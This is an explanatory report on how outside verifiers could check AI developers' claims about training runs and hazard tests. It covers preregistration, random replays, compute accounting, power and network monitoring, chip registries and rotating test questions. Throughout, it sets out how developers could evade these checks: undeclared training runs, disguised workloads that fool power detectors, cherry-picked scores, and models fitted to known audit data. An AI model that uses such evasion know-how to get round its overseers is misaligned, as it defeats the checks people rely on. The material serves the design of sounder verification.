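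Developers can also choose among models. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The study found that one company had privately tested 27 versions of a model before publishing the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. This case is less clear-cut than the 20 runs, because some versions may really have been better than others. But picking the top score favors luck as well as quality, and readers who don't know about the other 26 versions can't allow for that effect.

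### Registering a test before it runs

A log can expose this kind of selection if every run has to leave a trace before anyone knows its result. The following procedure applies the cosigned logs described earlier to evaluations. It is an inference from existing tools, not an established practice:

1. The developer writes a log entry with hashes of the model, questions, settings and grading rules. It also states how many runs it will do, how it will combine them and what result would count as a failure.
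2. The entry receives the next number in the sequence, and outside cosigners sign the log.
3. The test starts, and its result has to include that number.
4. Every number eventually needs an outcome, even if the run crashed.

If a developer registered 20 runs and published one, 19 registered numbers would have no result, and the verifier could ask about them. Crashes need a strict rule because whoever rents the enclave can switch it off. A developer that could watch the score during a run might stop every unpromising run and blame a technical fault. Google could not have done this in the AVERI trial because only AVERI could read the answers. In other cases, a verifier could count any unexplained stop as a failed test.

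The developer might also practice in private. It could run the test 20 times without registering anything, note which random seed gave the lowest score, and then register a single run with that seed. To prevent this, someone else should choose the seed after registration. The developer would then have only a 25% chance of passing with its one registered run, however often it had practiced. Registering another attempt would use up another number. If the questions are secret, as they were in the Google trial, the developer cannot practice on them.

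Scientists call the first step preregistration and use it to distinguish predictions from explanations devised afterward. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), publishing venues for AI research do not require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological hazards, requires a developer at minimum to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

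*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further by registering tests for models that did not yet exist. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tried their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the sampling settings and the rules for reading and excluding answers. They then used the first eligible new model, Grok 4.20, for the main analysis and five later ones for follow-ups. Nobody could have picked the configurations to suit those models. A regulator could similarly register the hazard test before the developer's training run reached step 100,000.

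The rules of an evaluation can change after they are registered. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recommends registering the rules before running the evaluation, yet its own project logged 147 amendments, halted four defective launches and kept every negative result. If careful work produces this many changes, a verifier can't treat each one as a sign of cheating. It matters more whether the developer logged the change before seeing the scores. In the earlier grading example, a rule for garbled answers would be much more credible if the developer had registered it before anyone knew that 13 exclusions were enough to pass.

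### A genuine score on a poor test

Signatures and registration protect the integrity of a result, meaning that the declared test produced it and nobody altered or cherry-picked it. They do not establish validity, which is whether the test measures the hazard it is supposed to measure. A hazard test can pass attestation even if it contains only easy questions, or questions that the model saw during training and learned to refuse.

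A test can also be too small. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one question in a thousand, a 260-question test will miss the problem about 77% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the smallest rate of harm a test is meant to detect, along with the types of harm, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. It also argues that independent evaluators should judge whether a test is large enough, covers the right cases and gives results that apply beyond its own questions. These evaluators have few settled standards to use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

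Keeping the questions secret makes validity harder for outsiders to judge. The MLCommons working groups that defined AILuminate's hazards included representatives from AVERI, but data suppliers wrote the questions under nondisclosure agreements, and most members of the groups never saw them. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could read the questions in confidence and sign an opinion that includes the test's hash, so that the developer could not substitute an easier test afterward. If the reviewer later found a mistake in the grading rules, someone with access to the raw answers could grade them again and use the hash in the enclave's record to confirm that they are the model's original answers.

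## Checking for undeclared training outside the record

A developer could keep a faithful log, pass every replay and publish a properly signed score, yet give customers a model that did not come from the logged training. Packaging engineers face a similar problem when a good seal sits on a container with a hole in the bottom, so they inspect the other ways in as well. The counterpart for AI records is a back-door check, which looks for routes by which a claim could be false while the main record stays intact. (The name has nothing to do with backdoored models.)

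### Four routes around the log

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the declared uses of AI chips and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They point out that a cheat will exploit whichever check the verifier does worse. Excellent replays therefore add little protection if nobody looks for a second, undeclared run.

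The table applies this idea to the example developer. The checks come from several proposals, but the list of routes is an inference from the packaging rule.

| Route | Example | Possible trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before the declared start | The supposedly untrained weights at step 0 have already learned from undeclared data | Starting weights that are not random | Regenerate them from a seed that the developer did not choose alone |
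| Changes after the last entry | The developer trains for 2,000 more steps after step 100,000 | Released weights with a different hash | Compare the released weights with the last checkpoint |
| A separate unlogged run | The developer trains a second model on the same chips | Chip time, electricity and network traffic that the log does not explain | Compute accounting |
| Deployment of another model | Customers reach a model that never took the hazard test | Answers that the recorded weights would not give | Repeat a random sample of customers' requests |

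Baker and colleagues list random starting weights as one safeguard. The developer and the verifier could each contribute a random number, hash the two together and use the result to seed a public procedure that generates the weights. The verifier can then run the procedure and compare hashes. If the developer starts from an existing model, the new model's log has to link to the existing model's log, and so on back to random weights.

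For checks after training, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. Comparing hashes at release links a file to its history, but the developer's servers could still load a different file. A model name that isn't tied to a specific file won't reveal the switch, so the servers would need the same hardware attestation used for the evaluation, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

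Without that hardware, a verifier could pick stored requests at random, run them through the recorded model and compare the answers with the stored ones. Baker and colleagues think the answers can match exactly if the developer records its random seeds, keeps requests in their original batches and uses whole-number arithmetic. The verifier also has to examine the code that serves customers, because that code could send safety-related questions to a safer model.

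### Compute accounting

These comparisons can't reveal a second model that the developer keeps for its own use, but training that model would still take up chips. In compute accounting, verifiers estimate how much work the known chips could have done, subtract the declared work and investigate the remainder.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the log covers 90 days. The declared run took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, a figure the verifier has confirmed from the code and some replays. The accounting has five steps:

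1. **Count the chip-hours.** 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million.
2. **Calculate the peak.** Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so together they could have done 7.8 × 10^25.
3. **Estimate utilization.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training reaches only a fraction of the peak speed. The verifier assumes 40%.
4. **Convert the declared work into chip-hours.** 2.8 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 19.4 million.
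5. **Subtract and investigate.** About 2.2 million chip-hours remain, or 10% of the total. Repairs, crashed jobs and small experiments might explain them.

The estimate of utilization is the weak point. According to Baker and colleagues, it can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, though about 50% is common for AI training. If the developer's engineers did better than the verifier assumed, the declared run finished sooner and left more time for something else:

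| Actual utilization | Chip-hours for the declared run | Chip-hours left over | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.4 million | 2.2 million | 0.3 × 10^25 operations |
| 45% | 17.3 million | 4.3 million | 0.7 × 10^25 operations |
| 50% | 15.6 million | 6.0 million | 1.1 × 10^25 operations |

At 50% utilization, the developer could hide the equivalent of about 39,000 of its training steps. Each percentage point of utilization allows another 7.8 × 10^23 operations, more than the 2,000 extra steps after step 100,000 would need. Compute accounting would therefore miss those steps, but comparing two hashes would expose them with almost no computation.

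How much a hidden run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations matters depends on the rule being enforced. A US executive order, in force from 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about nine times as many. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training let several data centers work together on one run. A run split across ten data centers with the same margin of error could exceed that threshold and stay hidden.

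A cautious verifier would assume 50% from the start. An honest developer that reached only 40% would then have to explain 6 million chip-hours instead of 2.2 million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers use their chips more efficiently, perhaps in return for payment, since the help would lower the developers' costs.

Baker and colleagues also describe two versions that rely more on physical measurements. In one, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. This number can exceed what the training method needs, because software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. A developer could pass off hidden work as recalculation, so the rules would have to limit recalculation. In the other, the verifier compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. It is unclear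 whether a developer could do the declared work in fewer chip-hours and still produce the expected pattern.

### Power meters

Every operation uses electricity, and a developer cannot edit the readings of a meter that someone else controls, but those readings may not reveal hidden work because the energy used per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a range of about 25 to 1 on Nvidia's A100 chip, mostly due to differences in number format. A developer could do its declared work efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

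The researchers then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out, as a multiple of the operations the machine could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. The worst case was 1.16, which is above 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. It occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, not far from the 36% in the example. The 1.16 bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a specific schedule that the researchers constructed could still hide at least 0.41.

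Further restrictions reduce the bound considerably, to 0.059 with the strictest set Kimpson and colleagues considered, which includes repeating the declared work under the observed operating conditions. If this bound applied to the example data center, the developer could still hide about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, or 16,000 training steps. The measurements covered one type of chip and came from its built-in energy counter, so an outside meter would need its own calibration.

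A power meter is better at detecting whether any training is taking place at all. Each training step has a burst of calculation followed by a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results, so a data center's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated data centers whose operators claimed to be mainly answering customers' requests. Using five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

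The researchers also tried eight disguises. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With this disguise, a small language model also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These findings have not yet been tested in a real data center, where other work with a regular rhythm could set off the alarm. The example developer's declared run also has a regular rhythm, so the detector would find training every day. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that working out which run a signal belongs to, and how large that run is, would require the less reliable energy measurements. The method is therefore better suited to a site that has declared no large training runs.

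Sensors closer to the chips can distinguish types of work in seconds. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It recognized training under three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99% of the time. Under the fourth, it recognized training 48% to 88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at that disguise. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

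In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training without a probe, using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their method was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. It adds the least overhead of any method here and may work well for a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. But a developer that owns the chips could replay old readings, much as someone might tamper with a seal reader, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect the readings.

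### Network taps, memory snapshots and staff

A network tap copies some of the data traveling between machines. Training spread over thousands of chips produces heavy traffic, and a verifier could compare a random sample of it with what the declared run should have sent. Taps between servers are more practical, because taps between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced components. Even a server tap handles around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Baker and colleagues say the main analytical task is still unsolved: confirming from the traffic that the machines ran only the declared code.

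For a site supposed to serve customers and not train models, limiting the traffic may be easier than analyzing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Text for customers would get through, but the much larger volume of data needed for training across many groups would not. They think minor modifications to existing technology would be enough, and the verifier would not need to see any code.

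Memory snapshots provide more direct evidence. A secure processor attached to each chip would occasionally save the chip's memory contents so that a verifier could compare them with the declared work. If the log places a snapshot between steps 41,000 and 42,000 of the run, replaying that stretch should produce matching weights. Random timing makes a long hidden run hard to conceal. If the hidden run took up 28% of the chip-hours, as in the last row of the utilization table, 15 random snapshots would have a better than 99% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the verifier would recognize the hidden run's weights, which the developer might have scrambled. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

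Reports from staff require no new hardware. Many people work on large models. The published contributor lists had 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Technicians and suppliers might also notice a second run. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. Each would read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were accurate. All visits would be the same length, so that the employer could not identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed.

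Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, but say it is unclear how well they work. A developer could limit a hidden run to a few loyal people, and such runs will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Rewards for whistleblowers might also encourage false accusations, so the verifier could pay only after confirming a report independently.

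By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the chip features, network taps and power sensors until substantial further research is done. These are three of the six verification layers they propose, and the other three rely on people.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of this accounting starts from a list of known chips. If the developer has another 10,000 chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about, the first data center's accounts can still balance.

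Some hidden equipment may be inside a known site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, checks building designs and visits during construction to make sure there are no secret rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. Inspectors would also have to look for power cables and backup generators that could supply hidden equipment without going through the meter.

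Separate sites are harder to find. Satellite images may show a large new building and the heat it gives off, but a developer could put its chips underground or in a building that appears to have another purpose. It could also rent chips. Rahman and Tajdari describe how a developer might split a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Financial records could help here, since someone has to pay each company.

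Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a registry could record where each chip goes. Inspectors would check a random sample. If 5,000 out of a million registered chips had gone to a secret site, inspectors who checked 1,000 at random would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one missing.

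The registry has to include the many chips that companies sold before it existed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips alone in 2024. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure controls for AI chips, expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret stockpiles, as they already do for nuclear material. They accept that some people would still obtain small numbers of unregistered chips, but think this would probably not matter for the most powerful models. That seems reasonable for now, but as training methods improve, the same number of hidden chips can produce a more capable model, so the gap in the registry may not remain acceptable.

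### Confidentiality and abuse

Developers have good reasons to object to these checks. A verifier with access to weights, data and code could steal them or pass them to a competitor, and a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The sensors are also a risk, since researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct model designs and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well with only one in 256 measurements, so a verifier could probably agree to record less detail, which might reveal less about the model.

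Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on a small computing cluster that both sides can trust. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls the room and what leaves it. The cluster can take in a great deal of secret information but releases only a short answer, such as whether the declared work accounts for the chips. The developer could take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to look for hidden functions, and inspectors could read the devices' logs on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do.

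To protect customers' requests as well, the developer could keep only a small random sample of them for a few days. The verifier would choose the sample from a list of hashes, so that neither side could steer it toward particular requests. Storage would cost about 0.01% as much as processing the requests.

Some versions of these controls can also shut chips down, which would give whoever operates them considerable power over other companies or countries. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and limiting the whole system to large-scale computing. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for staff interviews, because governments could easily abuse them.

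Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries that can't agree on whose hardware to trust could pass everything through two security processors, one from each side. The device would lock itself if their outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one processor would not be enough to falsify a result. A shared enclosure would still have to protect the comparison, and each side might want to build its own enclosure around the other's.

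## Changing the tests, keys and challenges over time

The last part of the packaging rule is to change custom markings before counterfeiters learn to copy them. Similarly, a hazard test loses its value after the developer has seen the questions, and a replay check loses its value if it always covers the same steps.

### How counterfeiters caught up with a hologram

Guilin Pharmaceutical, the Chinese manufacturer of the malaria drug artesunate, put a hologram on its packs. Newton, Fernández and colleagues (2008), in *A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade*, found 14 types of fake hologram in Southeast Asia by May 2006 and two more by February 2007. Some were crude stickers. The best fakes reproduced the company's name in microscopic letters and a registration code visible only under ultraviolet light. Until 2005, no fakes had the gold foil and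 registration number that Guilin used on packs for Myanmar, but fakes with both appeared in 2006.

Every copy had flaws. The outer ring of every fake hologram had misaligned blocks, and one type of pack spelled "tablet" as "tabtle". Using lenses, a microscope and an ultraviolet lamp, the investigators identified 195 of 391 samples as fake from the packaging alone, and chemical tests confirmed that all 195 contained little or no artesunate. Few patients would have had a microscope or a genuine pack for comparison.

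Health workers also had to keep revising their advice. *Counterfeit Artemisinin Derivatives and Africa* (Newton, Green and Fernandez, 2007) referred readers to warning sheet 5a, which covered the newest fakes. A sheet like this helps buyers, but it probably also shows counterfeiters which mistakes to fix.

According to the FDA's *Combating Counterfeit Drugs* (2004), commenters recommended "multiple, periodically changing, authentication measures" because well-financed counterfeiters can defeat any one of them. The agency decided not to require a specific technology, partly because doing so could help counterfeiters. It also planned guidance on how manufacturers should notify it when they change a product's markings. In Packaging World's *Anticounterfeiting the urgency grows*, the consultant John Bitner also says "you have to keep rotating your measures". This advice is expert judgment; the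 artesunate case shows that counterfeiters can copy even hidden markings, but it doesn't show that faster changes would have stopped them.

### Markings for patients, inspectors and laboratories

Healthcare Packaging's *Taking a Multi-Layered Approach to Pharmaceutical Counterfeits*, by a manager at the packaging company Essentra, divides security markings into three types. The last column of the table is an inference.

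| Type | Examples on medicines | Who can check it | Closest counterpart for AI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible (overt) | Holograms, color-shifting ink | Anyone who knows what to look for | Published hashes and signatures |
| Hidden (covert) | Microscopic text, ultraviolet ink | Inspectors with special equipment | Secret test questions |
| Laboratory-checked (forensic) | Molecular markers, biological tracers | A laboratory | Replays of training steps |

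Changing the visible markings makes them less useful to patients. Bishwal, Raturi and Zhen (2025), in *Combatting Counterfeiting in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, say that markings help patients and customers verify medicines. US rules require the labels of most over-the-counter medicines to identify every tamper-evident feature. But a patient who has learned to expect a blue seal may reject a genuine package with a green one, and a patient who knows that the seals change may accept a counterfeit package with a red one. Manufacturers can change hidden markings without confusing the public, but only informed inspectors benefit from those.

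Johnston warns that secrecy "is not a viable long-term security strategy", and that defenders must assume their opponents understand the hardware and the methods. The fake ultraviolet codes on artesunate packs support this. Johnston's Time Trap seal depends only on a short-lived secret, so knowing how it works doesn't help an intruder predict its next code.

AI verifiers can likewise publish how many stretches they will replay and how they will choose them, as long as nobody can predict which stretches the method will select. The public then knows what a proper check looks like, and the developer gains little from knowing it too. This largely avoids the conflict that drug manufacturers face.

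Three parts of an AI verification system seem worth changing regularly:

| What changes | The risk if it stays the same or becomes known early | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The developer trains the model to pass them | After the developer has seen them |
| Replay positions | The developer trains honestly only where the verifier will look | For every run |
| Signing keys | A thief who copies a key can keep signing false entries | After every entry or session |

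A forger could exploit a change by presenting a counterfeit hologram as this year's design, or a false signing key as the latest one. The chained signatures in Liu and Sharma's system let a verifier tell whether a new key is genuine, but a new hologram has no such link to the old one. The new marking also has to be hard to defeat. New Jersey had trouble with this when it repeatedly changed the seals on its voting machines.

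### Why the commitment comes first

For replay checks, the developer should commit to its checkpoints before anyone draws the positions to be replayed. If it knew the positions first, it could do the declared training only on those stretches and invent the rest.

Suppose the developer falsifies 20 of the 100 stretches in the example run, and the verifier replays 10. If each replay exposes a false stretch, the verifier's chance of catching at least one depends on how many positions the developer knew in advance:

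| Positions known in advance | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 5 of 10 | 70% |
| 8 of 10 | 39% |
| All 10 | 0% |

A verifier who always replayed every tenth stretch would be in the situation shown in the last row after the first inspection. The checks would take as much work as random ones, and the results would look just as reassuring.

*SciCheck* tests a system based on random draws. The trainer commits to checkpoints at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). The verifier then chooses segments using a random value that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. In the experiments, dishonest trainers stopped early and faked the rest of the run.

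With 10 checks, the formula for random replays gives a 35% chance of passing when a tenth of the run is fabricated. The measured rates were 31% to 49%, depending on the type of model. For the type with the highest rate, 22 of 45 of these partly fabricated runs passed, and in 21 of the 22, no check landed on a fabricated segment. When 30% of the run was fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was, none did. To catch 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated, the verifier would need 29 checks.

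The replays were essential because three programs that looked for unusual statistics did barely better than chance at telling fabricated records from honest ones. The fabricated records included summary statistics copied from genuine training with a little noise added.

The models had at most 500,000 weights, and the researchers did not build the part of the system that records commitments on a ledger. Checking one submission took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier first trained a reference model.

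#### Draws that reveal too much

Drawing positions during the run saves storage, because the trainer can delete the checkpoints that the verifier doesn't select. In *SciCheck*, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed, the trainer can count them and, after the last one, fabricate the rest of the run without risk.

In the example, suppose the verifier announces its draws after every ten stretches and will make ten in total. There is a 33% chance that it will have announced all ten before the last ten stretches begin. The developer could then falsify those stretches, a tenth of the run, knowing that nobody would replay them.

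*SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability. If the example verifier gives every segment a 10% chance, past draws don't help predict future ones. The number of replays would then vary, usually between 4 and 16, so the verifier would have to plan for more than ten. The alternative is to select segments only after the developer has committed to the whole run, which means storing every checkpoint until then.

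The developer must not control which steps are drawn for replay either. Liu and Sharma's software derives its draws from the record, so a developer that could calculate them privately could keep making harmless changes to the record until the draw missed a false step. With 1% of steps replayed, the draw would usually miss it on the first version. The only safeguard is the disguised program that handles these calculations. Using a random value from an outside source, published after the developer commits to the record, would remove this weakness.

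### A certified model that fails on new data

Tests have the same problem as replay positions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied systems in which a company uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its private model meets a standard on an auditor's dataset. They found that a company that already knew the audit data could certify a model as more than 99% accurate on it, even though the model was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source.

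One of their examples is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. It sees the audit cases in advance and creates training data that teaches its model to answer those cases correctly and deny most others. The insurer then commits to the model, proves its accuracy on the audit cases and uses the same model for customers, and the cryptography works perfectly throughout. A proof of correct training wouldn't help, because the insurer did train the model correctly on the data it made up.

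The researchers tested the attack on six standard datasets, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 cases. It also worked against fairness audits. Models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit treated them almost as unequally as possible on other data. The attack could work even when the attacker knew only a small part of the audit data. Two common statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data never detected it.

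Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models and easier to manipulate in this way. In a test with neural networks on employment data, average accuracy was 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on new data. That 19-point gap is much smaller, but it would still be enough to get a dangerous model past the 60% limit in the example. The researchers describe their evidence on neural networks as preliminary, and they did not test language models.

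Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three did not protect against this kind of attack. Three more did not say clearly when the company would see the audit data, but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. Of the three that resisted the attack, two also check the model while customers are using it. In the third, the company commits to its model before the client reveals the test. The researchers stress that the vulnerable schemes' proofs are valid, but the proofs apply only to the audited data, while regulators and customers usually care about how the model will behave afterward.

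#### Drawing the questions afterward

The fix is to use audit data that is independent of both the model and its training data. As in Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test. The auditor then draws a fresh random sample of cases, and the developer proves that the model meets the standard on it.

The theorem behind this method connects the result on the sample to the model's behavior on the whole population of cases. It requires that the test rarely fail a model that meets the standard and rarely pass one that is clearly below it. If the commitment and the proof system are also secure, a dishonest developer's chance of certifying a bad model is roughly the test's error rate.

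For accuracy, let t be the acceptable error rate, n the number of fresh cases and δ a safety margin. The auditor passes a model whose error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is t or lower, and the chance of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, are then each at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, both are below 1 in 1,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

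The same formula can be applied to the hazard test by counting hazardous answers as errors. Suppose the verifier wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a model whose true score is above 60%:

| Fresh questions | Highest score that passes | True score at which a model is almost certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 47.9% | 35.8% or lower |
| 10,000 | 58% | 56% or lower |
| 40,000 | 59% | 58% or lower |

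The 260-question test would therefore need a pass mark much stricter than 60%, and would fail many acceptable models. The formula is cautious by design. A calculation made for yes-or-no results would allow a pass mark of around 50%, which is still far below the limit.

The theorem also assumes that the auditor can draw random cases from the population that matters. This is fairly realistic for insurance claims, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous requests to an AI model, and users may invent new kinds after the test. A fresh sample from a narrow set of questions would support a reliable conclusion only about that set.

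The repair also fails for some properties. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any person in its training data. A company can weaken this protection by including several copies of someone's record and still produce a valid proof that it followed the private training procedure. Fresh test cases don't help because the problem is in the training data, which the company chose. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, but leave an efficient version to future work.

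### The cost of a new test

Replay positions and signing keys are essentially random numbers, so changing them takes very little work. Replacing test questions takes much more because experts have to write them and decide how to grade the answers. Luck and colleagues give auditors three options: regularly collect new data, use further cryptography to hide the questions during the test, or keep auditing the model on users' data. They also note that the work of producing a zero-knowledge proof typically grows with the number of cases, so a 40,000-question test takes more work than a smaller one both to write and to prove.

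Hiding the questions allows the auditor to reuse them, as AVERI could after its enclave trial with Google. But the developer still learns something from each result. A score on 260 questions can take 261 values, so it gives the developer up to about 8 bits of information, while a pass or fail gives at most 1 bit. A developer that submits many versions and releases whichever passes is fitting its model to the test, even if it never sees the questions. The verifier could limit the number of attempts, retire the questions after a set number of uses, and report only passes and failures, though this last measure would also give the public less information.

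New questions make scores harder to compare. Suppose last year's model scored 58% and this year's scores 61% on a new set. The new model may be more hazardous, or the new questions may be more likely to provoke hazardous answers from any model. The rise could also be due to chance. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a 3-point rise is weak evidence of any change.

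The 60% limit has the same problem. If the new questions are easier to refuse, the limit becomes more lenient even though it stays at 60%.

One solution would be to give last year's model the new questions too. The hash in the log identifies its weights, which cannot have been tuned to questions that nobody had written yet. Another would be to repeat some hidden questions every year and use them to adjust for differences in difficulty, as exam boards often do, but the repeated questions would be the most likely to leak. Retesting the old model seems better when the developer still has the software to run it.

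### Markers in the training data

Drug manufacturers can also mix a chemical marker, or taggant, into the medicine itself. A possible equivalent is marker data, a few harmless examples that the verifier chooses and the developer has to include in training. *OVIG* mentions three related methods that already exist: watermarks, "radioactive" data and a form of verifiable fine-tuning that uses backdoors. All three leave evidence in the model that someone can look for later.

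The idea of using such markers as a changing seal is inferred from the packaging rule. After the developer commits to the checkpoint from step 41,000, the verifier could send it a newly generated random sentence to include in the next stretch of training. If the model at step 42,000 predicts that sentence better than similar sentences the verifier kept secret, this is evidence that the developer trained on the new sentence after receiving it, and so could not have prepared that checkpoint months earlier. Using a different sentence for each stretch would make it harder for the developer to invent the whole run in advance.

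The marker would have to be strong enough to detect but too weak to affect the model's other behavior, and only experiments could show whether one sentence is enough in a very large model. It would also be weak evidence about the rest of the data, since a developer could train a different model in secret and add the required sentence at the end of each stretch. *OVIG* similarly warns that, under existing methods, a provider can preserve a watermark while skipping work or altering the calculations. The verifier would therefore still need to replay some of the steps around each marker.

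## When several layers add protection and when they fail together

A verifier could check the example run with a cosigned log, random replays, a fresh hazard test and a power meter at the data center. Any of these can fail, and combining them helps more if they fail for different reasons.

### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose three layers each detect 70% of alterations, independently of one another. The probability that all three miss an alteration is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Together they would detect more alterations than a single layer that detects 95%.

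Now suppose that one time in ten, a single event disables all three layers. It might be a power cut, a bug in software they share or a bribed administrator with access to all of them. The chance of missing an alteration becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 12.4%

This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several indicators at once. Here it makes a missed alteration more than four times as likely. The table also shows how often at least one layer raises a false alarm, assuming each independently flags 2% of honest records.

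| Layers | Missed if the layers are independent | Missed if a common cause disables all of them one time in ten | Honest records that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

The common cause keeps the miss rate at 10% or higher, however many layers the verifier adds. Going from three layers to six barely lowers it and nearly doubles the false alarms. Halving the frequency of the common cause to one time in twenty would help more, reducing the miss rate with three layers to 7.6%.

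A fixed probability makes sense for accidents such as power cuts, but a cheating developer can cause failures deliberately. If it knows that all three layers rely on the same administrator, it will try to bribe that person, and the layers may fail together much more often than one time in ten. Similarly, two of the three barriers on the Tylenol capsules poisoned in 1986 depended on glue, so a way to defeat the glue could defeat both.

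Software is a likely source of common-cause failures because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Running the same checking program on three computers protects the verifier from a broken computer but not from a bug in the program. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, use past accidents to show that the risk is real. They surveyed research, safety standards and civil aircraft programs and found that people recognize the problem but have no preferred way to protect against it.

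The multiplication also assumes that all three layers can detect the same alteration. If the log detects later edits, replays detect false training steps and the power meter detects hidden runs, then only one layer can detect each kind of cheating. The developer can choose the kind that is easiest to hide, which has a 30% or higher chance of going undetected.

### How nuclear inspectors combine seals and cameras

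The IAEA has dealt with these problems for decades. Its inspectors start by comparing measurements of nuclear material with the operator's accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material. If they show nothing suspicious, the inspectors can often rely on the earlier measurements.

Some material is very difficult to measure again, such as thick-walled casks in long-term storage that nobody intends to open for regular stocktaking, an example Richter gives in *Containment and Surveillance*. In *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems*, Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues studied how combinations of devices could reduce the need to remeasure such material. Redundant devices are not always independent. Two cameras of the same model are redundant because one can take over if the other breaks, but they are not independent if the same power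 cut stops both.

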